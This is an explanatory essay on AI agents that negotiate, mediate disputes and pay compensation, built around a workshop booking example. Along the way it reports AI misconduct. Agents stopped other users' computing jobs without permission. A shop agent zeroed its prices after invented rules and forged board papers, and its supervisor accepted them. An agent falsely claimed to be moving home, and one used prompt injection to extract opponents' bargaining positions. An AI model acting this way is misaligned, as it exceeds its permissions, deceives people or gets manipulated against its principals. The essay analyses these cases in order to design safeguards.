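| A queue for software changes before a release | Value of completed changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
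| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one user had a special request. The shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

A payment contract would not fix many of these failures, because the agents often had no selfish reason for them. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, someone almost always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent received it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%.

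A payment service should have a similar block. If Ben writes "I can't clean on Thursday after all" while Ana's agent is signing the contract, the service should block the signature until the agent has read his message.

Other failures look more like conflicts that a contract could settle. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved a higher total than runs of the same scenario without it, but some users lost work they had not agreed to give up. A contract could let an agent buy the computing time from the user who holds it instead of taking it.

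Separate agents sometimes did better than a shared one. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's separate Opus 5 agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending a call, their success rate rose to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%. Smaller teams with a computing budget also beat the shared agent when they were given a leader that ranked jobs by value. A deployer should try fixes like these before taking away people's separate representatives or adding payments.

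### What games can show about people

Game theory is good for finding loopholes. Most people probably wouldn't think of paying Ben for their own cleaning, and the proof about the bench doesn't show that Ana would. But a representative instructed to get the best result might find that promise, and could then use it in every similar dispute. A deployer should therefore close the loophole even if no human member has ever exploited it.

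The experiments are less useful for predicting how often people will cooperate. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, where the score equals the share of cooperative choices, contracts raised cooperation from 10% to 84%. In the two experiments with people, promised payments raised it to between 43% and 68%, from between 11% and about 25%. The games had different payoffs, and the models had to agree on a joint contract while people made separate offers, so these results don't show that AI agents are better at cooperating than people.

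Games also assign each outcome a number that is supposed to include everything a player cares about. In a real workshop, the contract itself can change those numbers. For instance, a €2.50 charge might displace Ben's sense of duty if he comes to think that he may skip the cleaning as long as he pays. The models in CoopEval were told to care only about points, so they could not react that way.

Finally, the software in these games has an exact record of what everyone did, but Ana and Ben would have to decide what counts as a clean bench and who checks it. If Ben wipes the surface but leaves metal shavings in the vice, they could have a new argument about €2.50 even with a perfectly designed contract. They could agree to take a photograph after each cleaning and let Farah settle any disagreement. The workshop could then try the contract for a month, compare the state of the bench with the month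 before, and ask both members whether they would sign again.

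## Making the offer and obtaining consent

Ben's agreement to sell his Friday counts as consent when he knows whom the agent works for, understands the terms and what he will lose, and can refuse without losing anything except the deal. An agent can cover this in a few short messages.

### From the first message to the payment

These are the steps for Ana's representative. A mediator would go through them with both people.

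1. The agent tells Ben that it is an AI agent and acts for Ana. This comes first because Ben may tell a neutral booking assistant things he would keep from a buyer.
2. It learns what each person needs, in separate conversations. Ana can tell it what Friday is worth to her. It asks Ben what would make it possible for him to give up the day, but not for the lowest price he would take.
3. It asks Ben whether it may suggest a payment. If he says no, it can still propose a swap.
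4. It names the sum, says who will pay it and explains why.
5. It states what Ben would give up, including any drawback he might overlook.
6. It tells him that he can refuse without giving a reason, and it leaves him time to think.
7. If he accepts, it writes out the terms, shows both people the same text and asks them to confirm it.
8. The payment service pays Ben when the calendar shows the change, and sends both of them a receipt.

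Even for a sum this small, the agent should ask permission before mentioning money, because asking takes one sentence and lowers the risk that the offer backfires. The agent can skip this question if the workshop's published rules already invite members to sell their slots. Ana's mandate allows only one offer and one reminder, so she would have to amend it to allow the question.

An agent should not treat silence, or a friendly reply to an earlier price, as consent. If Ben's own assistant answers for him, Ana's agent should ask whether Ben has authorised it to sell, since permission to move his bookings doesn't necessarily include permission to sell them.

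### What to write to Ben

The table sets a bad version of each message beside a better one. It assumes that Friday slots have recently sold for about €68.

| Purpose | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Hi Ben, it's your booking assistant. Good news about your Friday slot!" | "Hello Ben. I'm an AI agent acting for Ana, who would like to use the workshop this Friday. You have that slot. What would make it possible for you to give it up, and may I suggest a payment? You can say no without giving a reason." |
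| The sum and the payer | "You qualify for a €61 payment, the highest available." | "Ana would pay you €68 of her own money to make up for losing the day. Friday slots have recently sold for about that much." |
| What Ben gives up | "You can easily book another day." | "You would lose all of this Friday. The next free Friday is six weeks away." |
| Refusal and time | "This offer ends in ten minutes. If you'd rather let Ana down, please tell us why." | "The offer is open until Wednesday at 6 p.m. If you say no or don't answer, you keep your slot. I may send one reminder." |
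| Answering a question about Ana's limit | "No, she can't go any higher." | "I don't discuss how high Ana would go. You're welcome to name another price." |
| Terms | "Thanks, all done!" | "Please confirm that you will give Ana your slot this Friday and that she will pay you €68 once the calendar shows the change. She gets a refund if the slot hasn't moved by Thursday noon or if the workshop closes on Friday." |

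Some of the bad messages mislead or pressure Ben without telling an outright lie. The company may really call its product a booking assistant, and Ben may really be able to book another day. But "you qualify" makes Ana's purchase look like a benefit from the workshop, and the agent first mentions her name when it is trying to make Ben feel guilty about refusing.

Ben can compare the offer with the recent price. The agent should quote that price every time, even when Ana is offering less. If it quotes the price only when doing so helps Ana, it will mislead members when they most need the comparison.

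A polite message probably won't put Ana at a disadvantage. Colliander describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as jobs and leases. Warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. Both sides were software, so the results don't show how Ben would react to a warm message. Warmth also would not excuse the bad versions above.

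### Asking Ana to approve a price

Suppose Ben asks for €75, and Ana's agent needs her approval to accept. The agent could write to her, "Great news, I've got Ben to agree to €75! Shall I go ahead?" Ana would probably say yes without learning that €75 was Ben's opening demand.

A better message would read, "Ben is asking for €75. Friday slots have recently sold for about €68, and you told me this one is worth €90 to you. I can accept, offer him less or stop. If you don't answer by Wednesday at 6 p.m., he keeps the slot."

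This message makes no recommendation, because even experts tend to go along with an agent's preference. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly selected which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time.

Some of the analysts would have chosen the recommended option anyway, and following advice is sensible when several answers are reasonable. They were also not spending their own money. Still, if Ana approves an offer after her agent has urged her to accept, her approval is weak evidence that she decided for herself. If she asks for a recommendation, the agent can give one with its reasons, including the case for offering less.

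### Learning what each person needs

Human mediators often talk to each party alone before bringing them together, which they call pre-mediation. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantial conversation of this kind in civil cases and 61% had none in family cases. The reasons include time and cost, which constrain software less.

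Bergen and Kraus built a pre-mediation system from several copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One copy talked to the person, and another estimated the person's priorities and mood. A third checked each message before it went out and rejected any that asked two questions at once or merely agreed with the person. A fourth wrote a report for the human mediator.

In the first experiment, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI system for eight to ten minutes, and eighteen to a professional mediator. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by a similar amount in both groups. Neither group felt better prepared to understand the roommates' point of view.

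The AI system also estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a root-mean-square error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. But it agreed with people too readily. Affirming content appeared in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% of the humans' messages, and students often called it "too positive". Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to it, by 0.20 points on average, but 0.36 points less important after talking to a human mediator.

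This could easily spoil a trade. If ten minutes of sympathy convince Ben that his Friday is worth €80 rather than €60, he will turn down €68. An agent can take his plans seriously without telling him how important they are, and it can ask whether another day would do. Bergen and Kraus made a similar change for a second experiment, telling the system to challenge vague answers and ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" Affirming content fell to 16.8%.

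The students reported how ready they felt but never negotiated with the roommates, so the first experiment can't show that the preparation led to better agreements. With so few people, it could also have missed a real difference between the AI and the human mediators. None of the disputed issues involved a payment.

### AI mediators in a heated dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) studied a dispute that had already begun. They asked 164 people in the United States to play a seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey. The buyer had ordered the jersey for a sick nephew, claimed the wrong one had arrived and wanted a refund. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other.

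GPT-4o always played the buyer. Each seller divided 100 points among the refund, the buyer's review, their own review and an apology, according to how much they cared about each. The sellers then argued with the buyer in a text chat with no mediator, a human mediator or an AI mediator. The human mediators were recruited online and did not need mediation experience. For the AI mediator, after every message GPT-5 mini rated the need to step in, and the larger GPT-5 wrote to the parties when the rating was above seven out of ten. Human and AI mediators received the same basic instructions and could see both sides' points.

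| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Trade-offs suggested, per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 0.38 |
| None | 59 | 54% | – |
| Human | 50 | 58% | 0.07 |

The AI group reached agreement most often, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The difference in how often mediators suggested trade-offs is much clearer. Mediators could step in after every message from the buyer or seller, and the AI used 38% of these opportunities to suggest a trade-off, compared with 7% for the humans. The AI's suggestions were also more specific. For example, it proposed that the buyer post a short apology and that the seller remove a review and give 20% store credit, while a human mediator told the parties only that both would "have to make some compromises".

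The average preferences show why a specific suggestion helps. A full refund was worth 57 points to the buyer, and avoiding one was worth about 39 to the seller. Removing the buyer's review was worth about 30 to the seller, while keeping it was worth only 14 to the buyer. If the buyer gets a refund and removes the review, rather than getting no refund and keeping it, the two sides' combined score on these issues rises from 53 to 87, but the seller loses about 9 points. An apology from the buyer, worth about 15 points to the seller, more than offsets that loss.

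Hale and Gratch found some evidence that the AI helped people reach such bargains. When the two sides' priorities differed most, they earned more points in total with an AI mediator than with a human one, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Hale and Gratch counted every walkout as zero points, so the total reflects both how often people agreed and how good their agreements were.

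Negative emotion in the sellers' messages also fell after the AI intervened, from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not change significantly after a human mediator's message. Another AI model scored the messages, and it agreed moderately well with human readers about anger but not at all about fear.

A refund was one of the issues, and the AI could suggest others, such as the store credit. But Hale and Gratch did not compare mediation with and without compensation, so they did not test whether offering money helps. Trained mediators might also do much better than the people in this experiment.

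The sellers' preferences changed during the dispute. The preferences they stated afterwards correlated only moderately (0.58) with their first answers. An agent should therefore not treat what Ben said on Monday as consent to a deal on Wednesday, and should ask him to confirm the final terms.

The participants learned only at the end which of the others were AI. That may be acceptable in an experiment with a debriefing, but an agent handling a real dispute should say at the start that it is an AI. Hale and Gratch also stress that an AI mediator must respect people's right to decide for themselves. A mediator that makes a proposal at more than a third of its opportunities strongly influences the result, even if nobody has to accept. It can reduce this influence by offering two or more options and reminding people that they can reject all of them.

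### Project Deal and prices that nobody questioned

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents trade belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

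The employees had agreed in advance to honour whatever their agents arranged, so they consented to the process but not to each deal. One man received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another person's agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a delay, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

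The researchers secretly ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In the real run and one of the others, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, as their agent. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. This let the researchers compare prices for the same item when different models sold it. For example, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

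| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | No |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is neutral | 4.05 compared with 4.06 | No |

The median price was $12, so a couple of dollars mattered. Yet people rated deals by the two models as equally fair, even though the survey showed them what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance.

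Some of this could have innocent explanations. The participants were colleagues trading things they mostly wanted to get rid of, and a few dollars may not have mattered to them. They may also have cared more about which items they got than about the prices. Each end of the fairness scale means unfair to a different side, so an average near 4 could include some lopsided deals that cancel out.

Even so, a deployer can't judge whether its agents treat people fairly by how satisfied those people are. Suppose members with a free agent sell their Fridays for €64 on average, and members with a paid agent get €69 for similar ones. The first group may be happy, because €64 is more than the slot was worth to them and nobody has told them about the €69. The deployer should compare prices by model and by type of customer, and rerun some negotiations with the agents swapped, as Anthropic did. It should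 also tell people how their price compares with recent sales before they accept.

Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference to how often items sold or how much buyers paid. Sellers with these instructions got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. One participant had asked for gentle bargaining instead, because he wanted his colleagues to think he was nice, not a haggler. An agent that bargains ruthlessly for someone like him risks his reputation and may not get him a better deal.

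### The book swap and permission to be generous

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled follow-up, a book swap held in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and had an agent trade on their behalf. They also ranked ten books so that the researchers could check how well each agent understood the person it represented.

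The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs. That is about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of ten books, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. A deployer that wants better deals should therefore probably improve the interview before the bargaining tactics.

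The researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions. Colliander reports that ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher than cooperative ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku with Opus improved the score six times as much.

凤凰网 reported that some of the cooperative agents settled for less appealing books so that nobody went without. The agents were following the experimenters' instructions, so this doesn't show that Claude would be as generous unprompted, but their principals still ended up with the less appealing books.

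An agent that knows so little about someone's taste can also misjudge how much that person would be giving up. It may give up a book its principal would have loved because it believes the difference is small.

In the workshop, such generosity could deprive Ana of compensation. Suppose her agent can get her either a Friday worth €90 to her or a Wednesday worth €75. If it takes the Wednesday, Farah can have the Friday. Otherwise, Farah gets nothing. Ana might be happy to give up the €15 difference to help Farah, or she might want Farah to pay her for it. If the agent takes the Wednesday without asking Ana, she doesn't get to make that choice, and Farah never learns that anyone did her a favour.

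The agent should ask Ana about this when she sets up her mandate, before she would have to disappoint a particular person by refusing. It could write: "Sometimes I could help another member by accepting a slot that suits you less. Should I never do that, do it only if they make up the difference, or do it for free when I think it costs you less than a sum you choose?" If she chooses a sum, the agent should tell her what it gave up each time it uses this permission, so she can correct its estimate or change her mind.

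## Keeping payments from rewarding threats and invented grievances

Once members know that an agent pays people who lose a slot, some may claim losses they never had, or book slots only to sell them. The agent then spends money on conflicts that its own payments caused.

### When a complaint pays

A complaint is worth making if the chance of compensation multiplied by the amount exceeds the cost of complaining. Suppose the workshop pays €40 to anyone whose booking it fails to honour, and Leo considers claiming, falsely, that the lathe was broken when he arrived. If he has a 30% chance of success, the claim is worth €12 to him on average. Writing it would take half an hour, which he values at €15, so he doesn't bother.

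An agent that can write the same €40 claim for 10 cents breaks even if one claim in 400 succeeds. If it files 5,000 false claims with different businesses and 1% succeed, it spends €500 and collects €2,000, for a profit of €1,500.

Agents also make small claims worthwhile for honest people. Someone who really lost €10 won't spend €15 worth of time to get it back, but an agent can claim it for them. If complaints surge after members start using agents, some members may be collecting what the workshop already owed them.

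People can also create the conflict. If booking is free and Friday slots sell for €68, a member whose agent reserves every Friday and finds buyers for 40% of them earns an average of €27.20 per booking. Ana would otherwise have taken the slot for free. Restaurants had this problem when people used bots to reserve tables and resold the reservations. In 2024, New York State banned third-party services from selling reservations without the restaurant's agreement. A workshop that lets members sell bookings should at least limit how many each member can hold at once.

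### Whether Coase's bargain invites extortion

In 1971, George Mumey raised a version of this problem against Coase's argument. Someone who can collect money for not causing harm has a reason to threaten harm they would not otherwise cause.

Suppose Nadia is allowed to play music until ten. Rehearsing on Tuesday evening is worth €20 to her but would deprive Tom of rest he values at €40. If he pays her €30 to skip it, the evening goes to the person who values it more, and each is €10 better off. She doesn't want to rehearse on Wednesday, and setting up her drums would be a €5 nuisance. But if she threatens to do it anyway, Tom might pay her another €30 for quiet he would otherwise have had for free. His agent may receive identical messages in both cases.

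Harold Demsetz replied in 1972 that extortion of this kind is a monopoly problem, because a person with other options can refuse and go elsewhere. But Tom can't go elsewhere, because he has only one upstairs neighbour.

He could also call Nadia's bluff, since she gains nothing by setting up her drums after he refuses. This works better against a neighbour than against software that makes the same threat to 1,000 people. If half of them pay €20 each, the software collects €10,000. Carrying out the threat against the other 500 at €5 each costs €2,500, so it can follow through and still profit, which makes the threat credible.

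In a lecture published in 1988, Coase objected that blackmailers use up resources collecting information that they then suppress in return for payment. By the same reasoning, every hour Nadia spends making her threat convincing is a waste, even if Tom can easily afford the €30.

Courts have disagreed about whether motive matters when someone has a right to do something that harms others. In an English case decided in 1895, Edward Pickles had begun draining his land above the springs that supplied Bradford's waterworks. The city said he only wanted it to buy him out, but the House of Lords ruled that his motive didn't matter because he had the right to drain his land. In 1915, France's highest court took the opposite view in the case of a landowner who had put up tall wooden frames with iron spikes beside an airship hangar, hoping that the hangar's owner would buy his land. The court upheld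 an order that he remove the spikes and pay damages.

The French approach suits a compensation scheme better, because a scheme that ignores motive will pay people who create nuisances like the spikes. An agent can't know Nadia's motive for certain, but it can consider whether she would rehearse on Wednesday if nobody could pay her to stop. If she has never rehearsed on Wednesdays before, she should have to show some reason other than the money.

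### What happened when agents controlled money

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees could bargain with it on Slack. Anthropic reported that they talked it into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When someone questioned a 25% employee discount in a shop where nearly every customer was an employee, the agent announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

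Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a supervising agent whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The supervisor rejected more than a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. A manager who looked only at discounts would have overestimated the improvement, because a refund loses all of a sale's revenue and a discount only part of it.

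The supervisor ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic had more success with fixed procedures, such as making the shopkeeper research costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. But Anthropic changed several things at once, and employees were also getting tired of asking for deals, so the figures don't show the separate effect of each change.

The *Wall Street Journal* then tested the system in its newsroom for three weeks. In Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, one reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent before it declared a free-for-all. A colleague cited an invented company rule, and the agent cut every price to zero. It had soon lost more than $1,000. A newer version with a supervisor held out for a while, until the first reporter produced forged board papers suspending the supervisor's authority. The supervisor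 accepted them, and prices went back to zero.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* mentions that the agent could make purchases of up to $80 on its own. Such a limit doesn't stop giveaways, because an agent that sets a price to zero isn't buying anything. A deployer has to cap refunds, credits and price cuts as well as payments.

Credits can cause the largest losses because no money leaves the account when the agent grants them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent that sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs counts this as a $49,000 loss, although the agent later cancelled orders from the promotion. The company's seven machines had combined sales of just over $14,000. At a customer's request, the agent was also rating each customer's trustworthiness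 in its messages, and it seemed to prioritize those scores over profit.

The people in these tests were trying to break the system, so ordinary customers would probably have taken less. The tests also used Claude models from 2025, and a newer one has shown the opposite fault. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year of running a vending business with a record average balance of $11,182, partly by ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. An agent that resists pressure to make undeserved payments may also refuse valid claims.

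### Pressure from other agents

An agent that pays compensation will increasingly deal with other agents rather than people. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament between AI agents. Contestants wrote instructions for the agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent then bargained with the others over a chair, a tenancy and a job.

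Warm agents did better in these roughly 180,000 negotiations because they reached more agreements. In the deals that were made, however, warm agents got less of the gain and dominant ones got more. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), one contestant told an agent to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. Other agents walked away from that agent so often that it struggled to get much for itself.

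Walking away is therefore a useful defence against threats, but not everyone can do it. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that people with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even with someone who treats them badly. Tom is in that position because he can't easily move out.

Another agent used prompt injection to get its opponents to disclose their private bargaining positions. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% for the impression it made. When Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate with the agents, the people's ratings correlated moderately with those of the AI opponents (0.54), so people may also resent such tactics. But a bad reputation hardly matters to someone who will file only one claim.

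If a claimant's agent learns that the workshop will pay up to €70, it will ask for €70 regardless of the loss. The tournament's overall winner prepared carefully, kept its plans from its opponents and still reached agreement 81% of the time, which suggests that secrecy doesn't have to prevent deals. The safest approach is to withhold the limit from the workshop's model and have separate software reject anything above it.

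A large budget can also make an agent careless. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models buy and sell products in simulated negotiations. Buyers with high budgets gave in more readily, even though they were always told to get the lowest price. Some also went over budget or paid more than the retail price. These were older models, but hiding the size of a compensation fund from the agent that spends it has no downside.

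### Fake proof of damage

Online shops often refund a customer who sends a photo of a damaged item. Practical Ecommerce explains that shops may not ask for cheap or perishable goods back, because shipping and inspection would cost more than the goods are worth. A customer who fakes the photo can therefore get a refund and keep the item.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used for E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, describes shoppers who used AI-made images and videos to seek refunds fraudulently. The OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports the same fraud on Amazon, Fnac and Vinted. On Vinted, where people sell second-hand clothes to one another, the victim may be an individual who sold a single coat.

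Reliable figures on false claims are scarce. *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Forter, which sells fraud prevention, found a 15% rise in refund claims with AI-doctored images. By June 2026, Forter was calling AI-generated damage claims the fastest-growing form of return abuse and warning of organised groups, according to *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (Retail Gazette, 2026). Forter benefits when retailers worry about fraud, and a growth rate doesn't show what share of claims are false.

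Some fake photos of damage are easy to spot. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* (2026) describes how the head of the bedding company Boll & Branch noticed that a tear in a customer's sheets didn't look like frayed cotton, and that one of the photos carried an AI watermark. Nobody knows how many claims with better fakes the company had already paid. Insurers and employers face the same problem because they also pay claims based on images, as the law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) points out.

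This fraud hurts honest people when companies respond by demanding more evidence. In April 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission asked for information about fraudulent claims in product recalls, including AI-generated claims. Foley's *When Recalls Go Rogue* notes that such fraud makes it harder for legitimate owners of recalled products to get a remedy.

### What safeguards cost honest claimants

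| Safeguard | What it discourages | What an honest claimant may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of loss | Claims with no evidence | Time and privacy, or the whole payment if they kept no record |
| Payment only for an existing entitlement | Claims by people who never had a slot | The payment, if they relied on an informal promise |
| Cap per person | Repeated claims | Money, if they are unlucky several times |
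| Fixed schedule of payments | Exaggeration and persistence | Any part of the loss above the set sum |
| Delay before payment | Bursts of claims that nobody has compared | The use of the money when they need it |
| Human review | Unusual claims and forged documents | Time, and some privacy |
| No payment for withdrawing a threat | Threats made for money | Very little, if the agent still pays for real losses |

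Asking for proof can cost more than it saves. Suppose 80 honest members and 20 dishonest ones each claim €40. Requiring a photo stops 15 of the dishonest claims and saves the workshop €600. But 12 honest members have no photo and lose €480, and all 80 spend €5 worth of time on the request, which adds €400. Honest members therefore lose €880 to save the workshop €600. The rule looks better if dishonest claims would have grown to 60 without it, because stopping three-quarters of those saves €1,800.

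AI-made photos weaken the case for this rule because they let more dishonest claims through, while honest members still have to make the same effort. The workshop should rely on records that claimants don't control, such as the calendar and the lathe's log. Checking those takes no effort from Ben and also shows whether he had a booking to lose.

A cap per person works only if the agent can tell people apart, because someone with ten accounts has ten caps. Reaching the cap should also trigger a review rather than an automatic refusal. Otherwise, if the workshop cancels three of a member's bookings in a month, the member gets nothing for the third, although the workshop caused all three losses.

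Making claimants wait a week for €40 does little to deter software from filing claims, but it hurts a member who is short of rent. Delay is mainly useful for giving the workshop time to compare claims and find twenty that contain the same photo. The agent could pay small, well-documented claims immediately and hold only those that arrive in a burst.

Human reviewers are harder to fool with forged board papers, provided they check the papers with the board, but they are slow. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand, and when its staff didn't respond for a while, one supervising agent filled its notes with references to a "nuclear payment" crisis. People waiting for a refund at least need to know who is handling their claim and when to expect an answer.

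A refundable deposit deters mass claims. If the agent that filed 5,000 false claims had to put down €5 for each and lost it when a claim failed, it would lose €24,750 in deposits to collect €2,000. An honest member with a 95% chance of success would lose an average of 25 cents per claim. The workshop should waive the deposit for anyone who can't afford it, and give forfeited deposits to charity so that it doesn't profit from rejecting claims.

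Paying someone to withdraw a threat can encourage more threats, even when it seems sensible in a single case. Tom would rather pay Nadia €20 than lose €40 worth of rest. But if paying her leads to two more €20 demands and he pays those too, he spends €60 in total. A published rule helps him refuse, because Nadia knows in advance that his agent can't make an exception.

The rule must still let the agent compensate people who have real losses but express themselves badly. If a customer writes that he will post a bad review unless he gets €40, the agent should check the log. If the workshop didn't honor his booking, he gets the €40 and may still post whatever he likes. Otherwise, he gets nothing. The agent doesn't pay him to delete the review in either case.

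### What an auditor should look for

An auditor should compare payments with losses as well as with the budget. The table lists six claims that a workshop's agent settled in one quarter. The loss figures come from the workshop's records and from receipts.

| Member | Messages to the agent | Recorded loss | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 | €60 | €30 |
| Farah | 3 | €40 | €30 |
| Leo | 12 | €20 | €70 |
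| Ana | 1 | €50 | €20 |
| Leo | 9 | €20 | €60 |
| Ben | 3 | €50 | €30 |
| **Total** | **30** | **€240** | **€240** |

The totals match, so checking the overall budget would not reveal a problem. But the agent is rewarding people for continuing to ask. Payments correlate almost perfectly with the number of messages (0.99), and each extra message is associated with about €4.50 more. Members who lost more tended to receive less (a correlation of −0.90).

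Repeated claims are a reason to review a person's claims, but they aren't evidence of abuse. Ben and Leo both claimed twice, so a list of repeat recipients would include both. Leo received €130 for losses of €40, while Ben received €60 for losses of €110.

The auditor should also check whether claims rise after the first payments. Suppose the workshop's log records 20 broken bookings in each of two quarters, and each broken booking can justify one claim. If claims rise from 8 to 16, honest members may just have learned about the scheme. If they rise to 45, at least 25 must be false or duplicates.

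Six claims are too few to prove a pattern, and people with complicated losses may have good reason to write more often. With several hundred claims, the auditor can compare members whose losses were about the same size. The auditor can also test the agent directly by sending it the same valid claim twice, once in a single message and once with twenty follow-ups. The agent should pay the same amount both times, and that amount should be more than zero.

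If the agent fails, the workshop should replace the agent's calculation with a fixed schedule. The workshop also owes Ben, Farah and Ana the €90 the agent underpaid them, even if it can't recover that sum from Leo.
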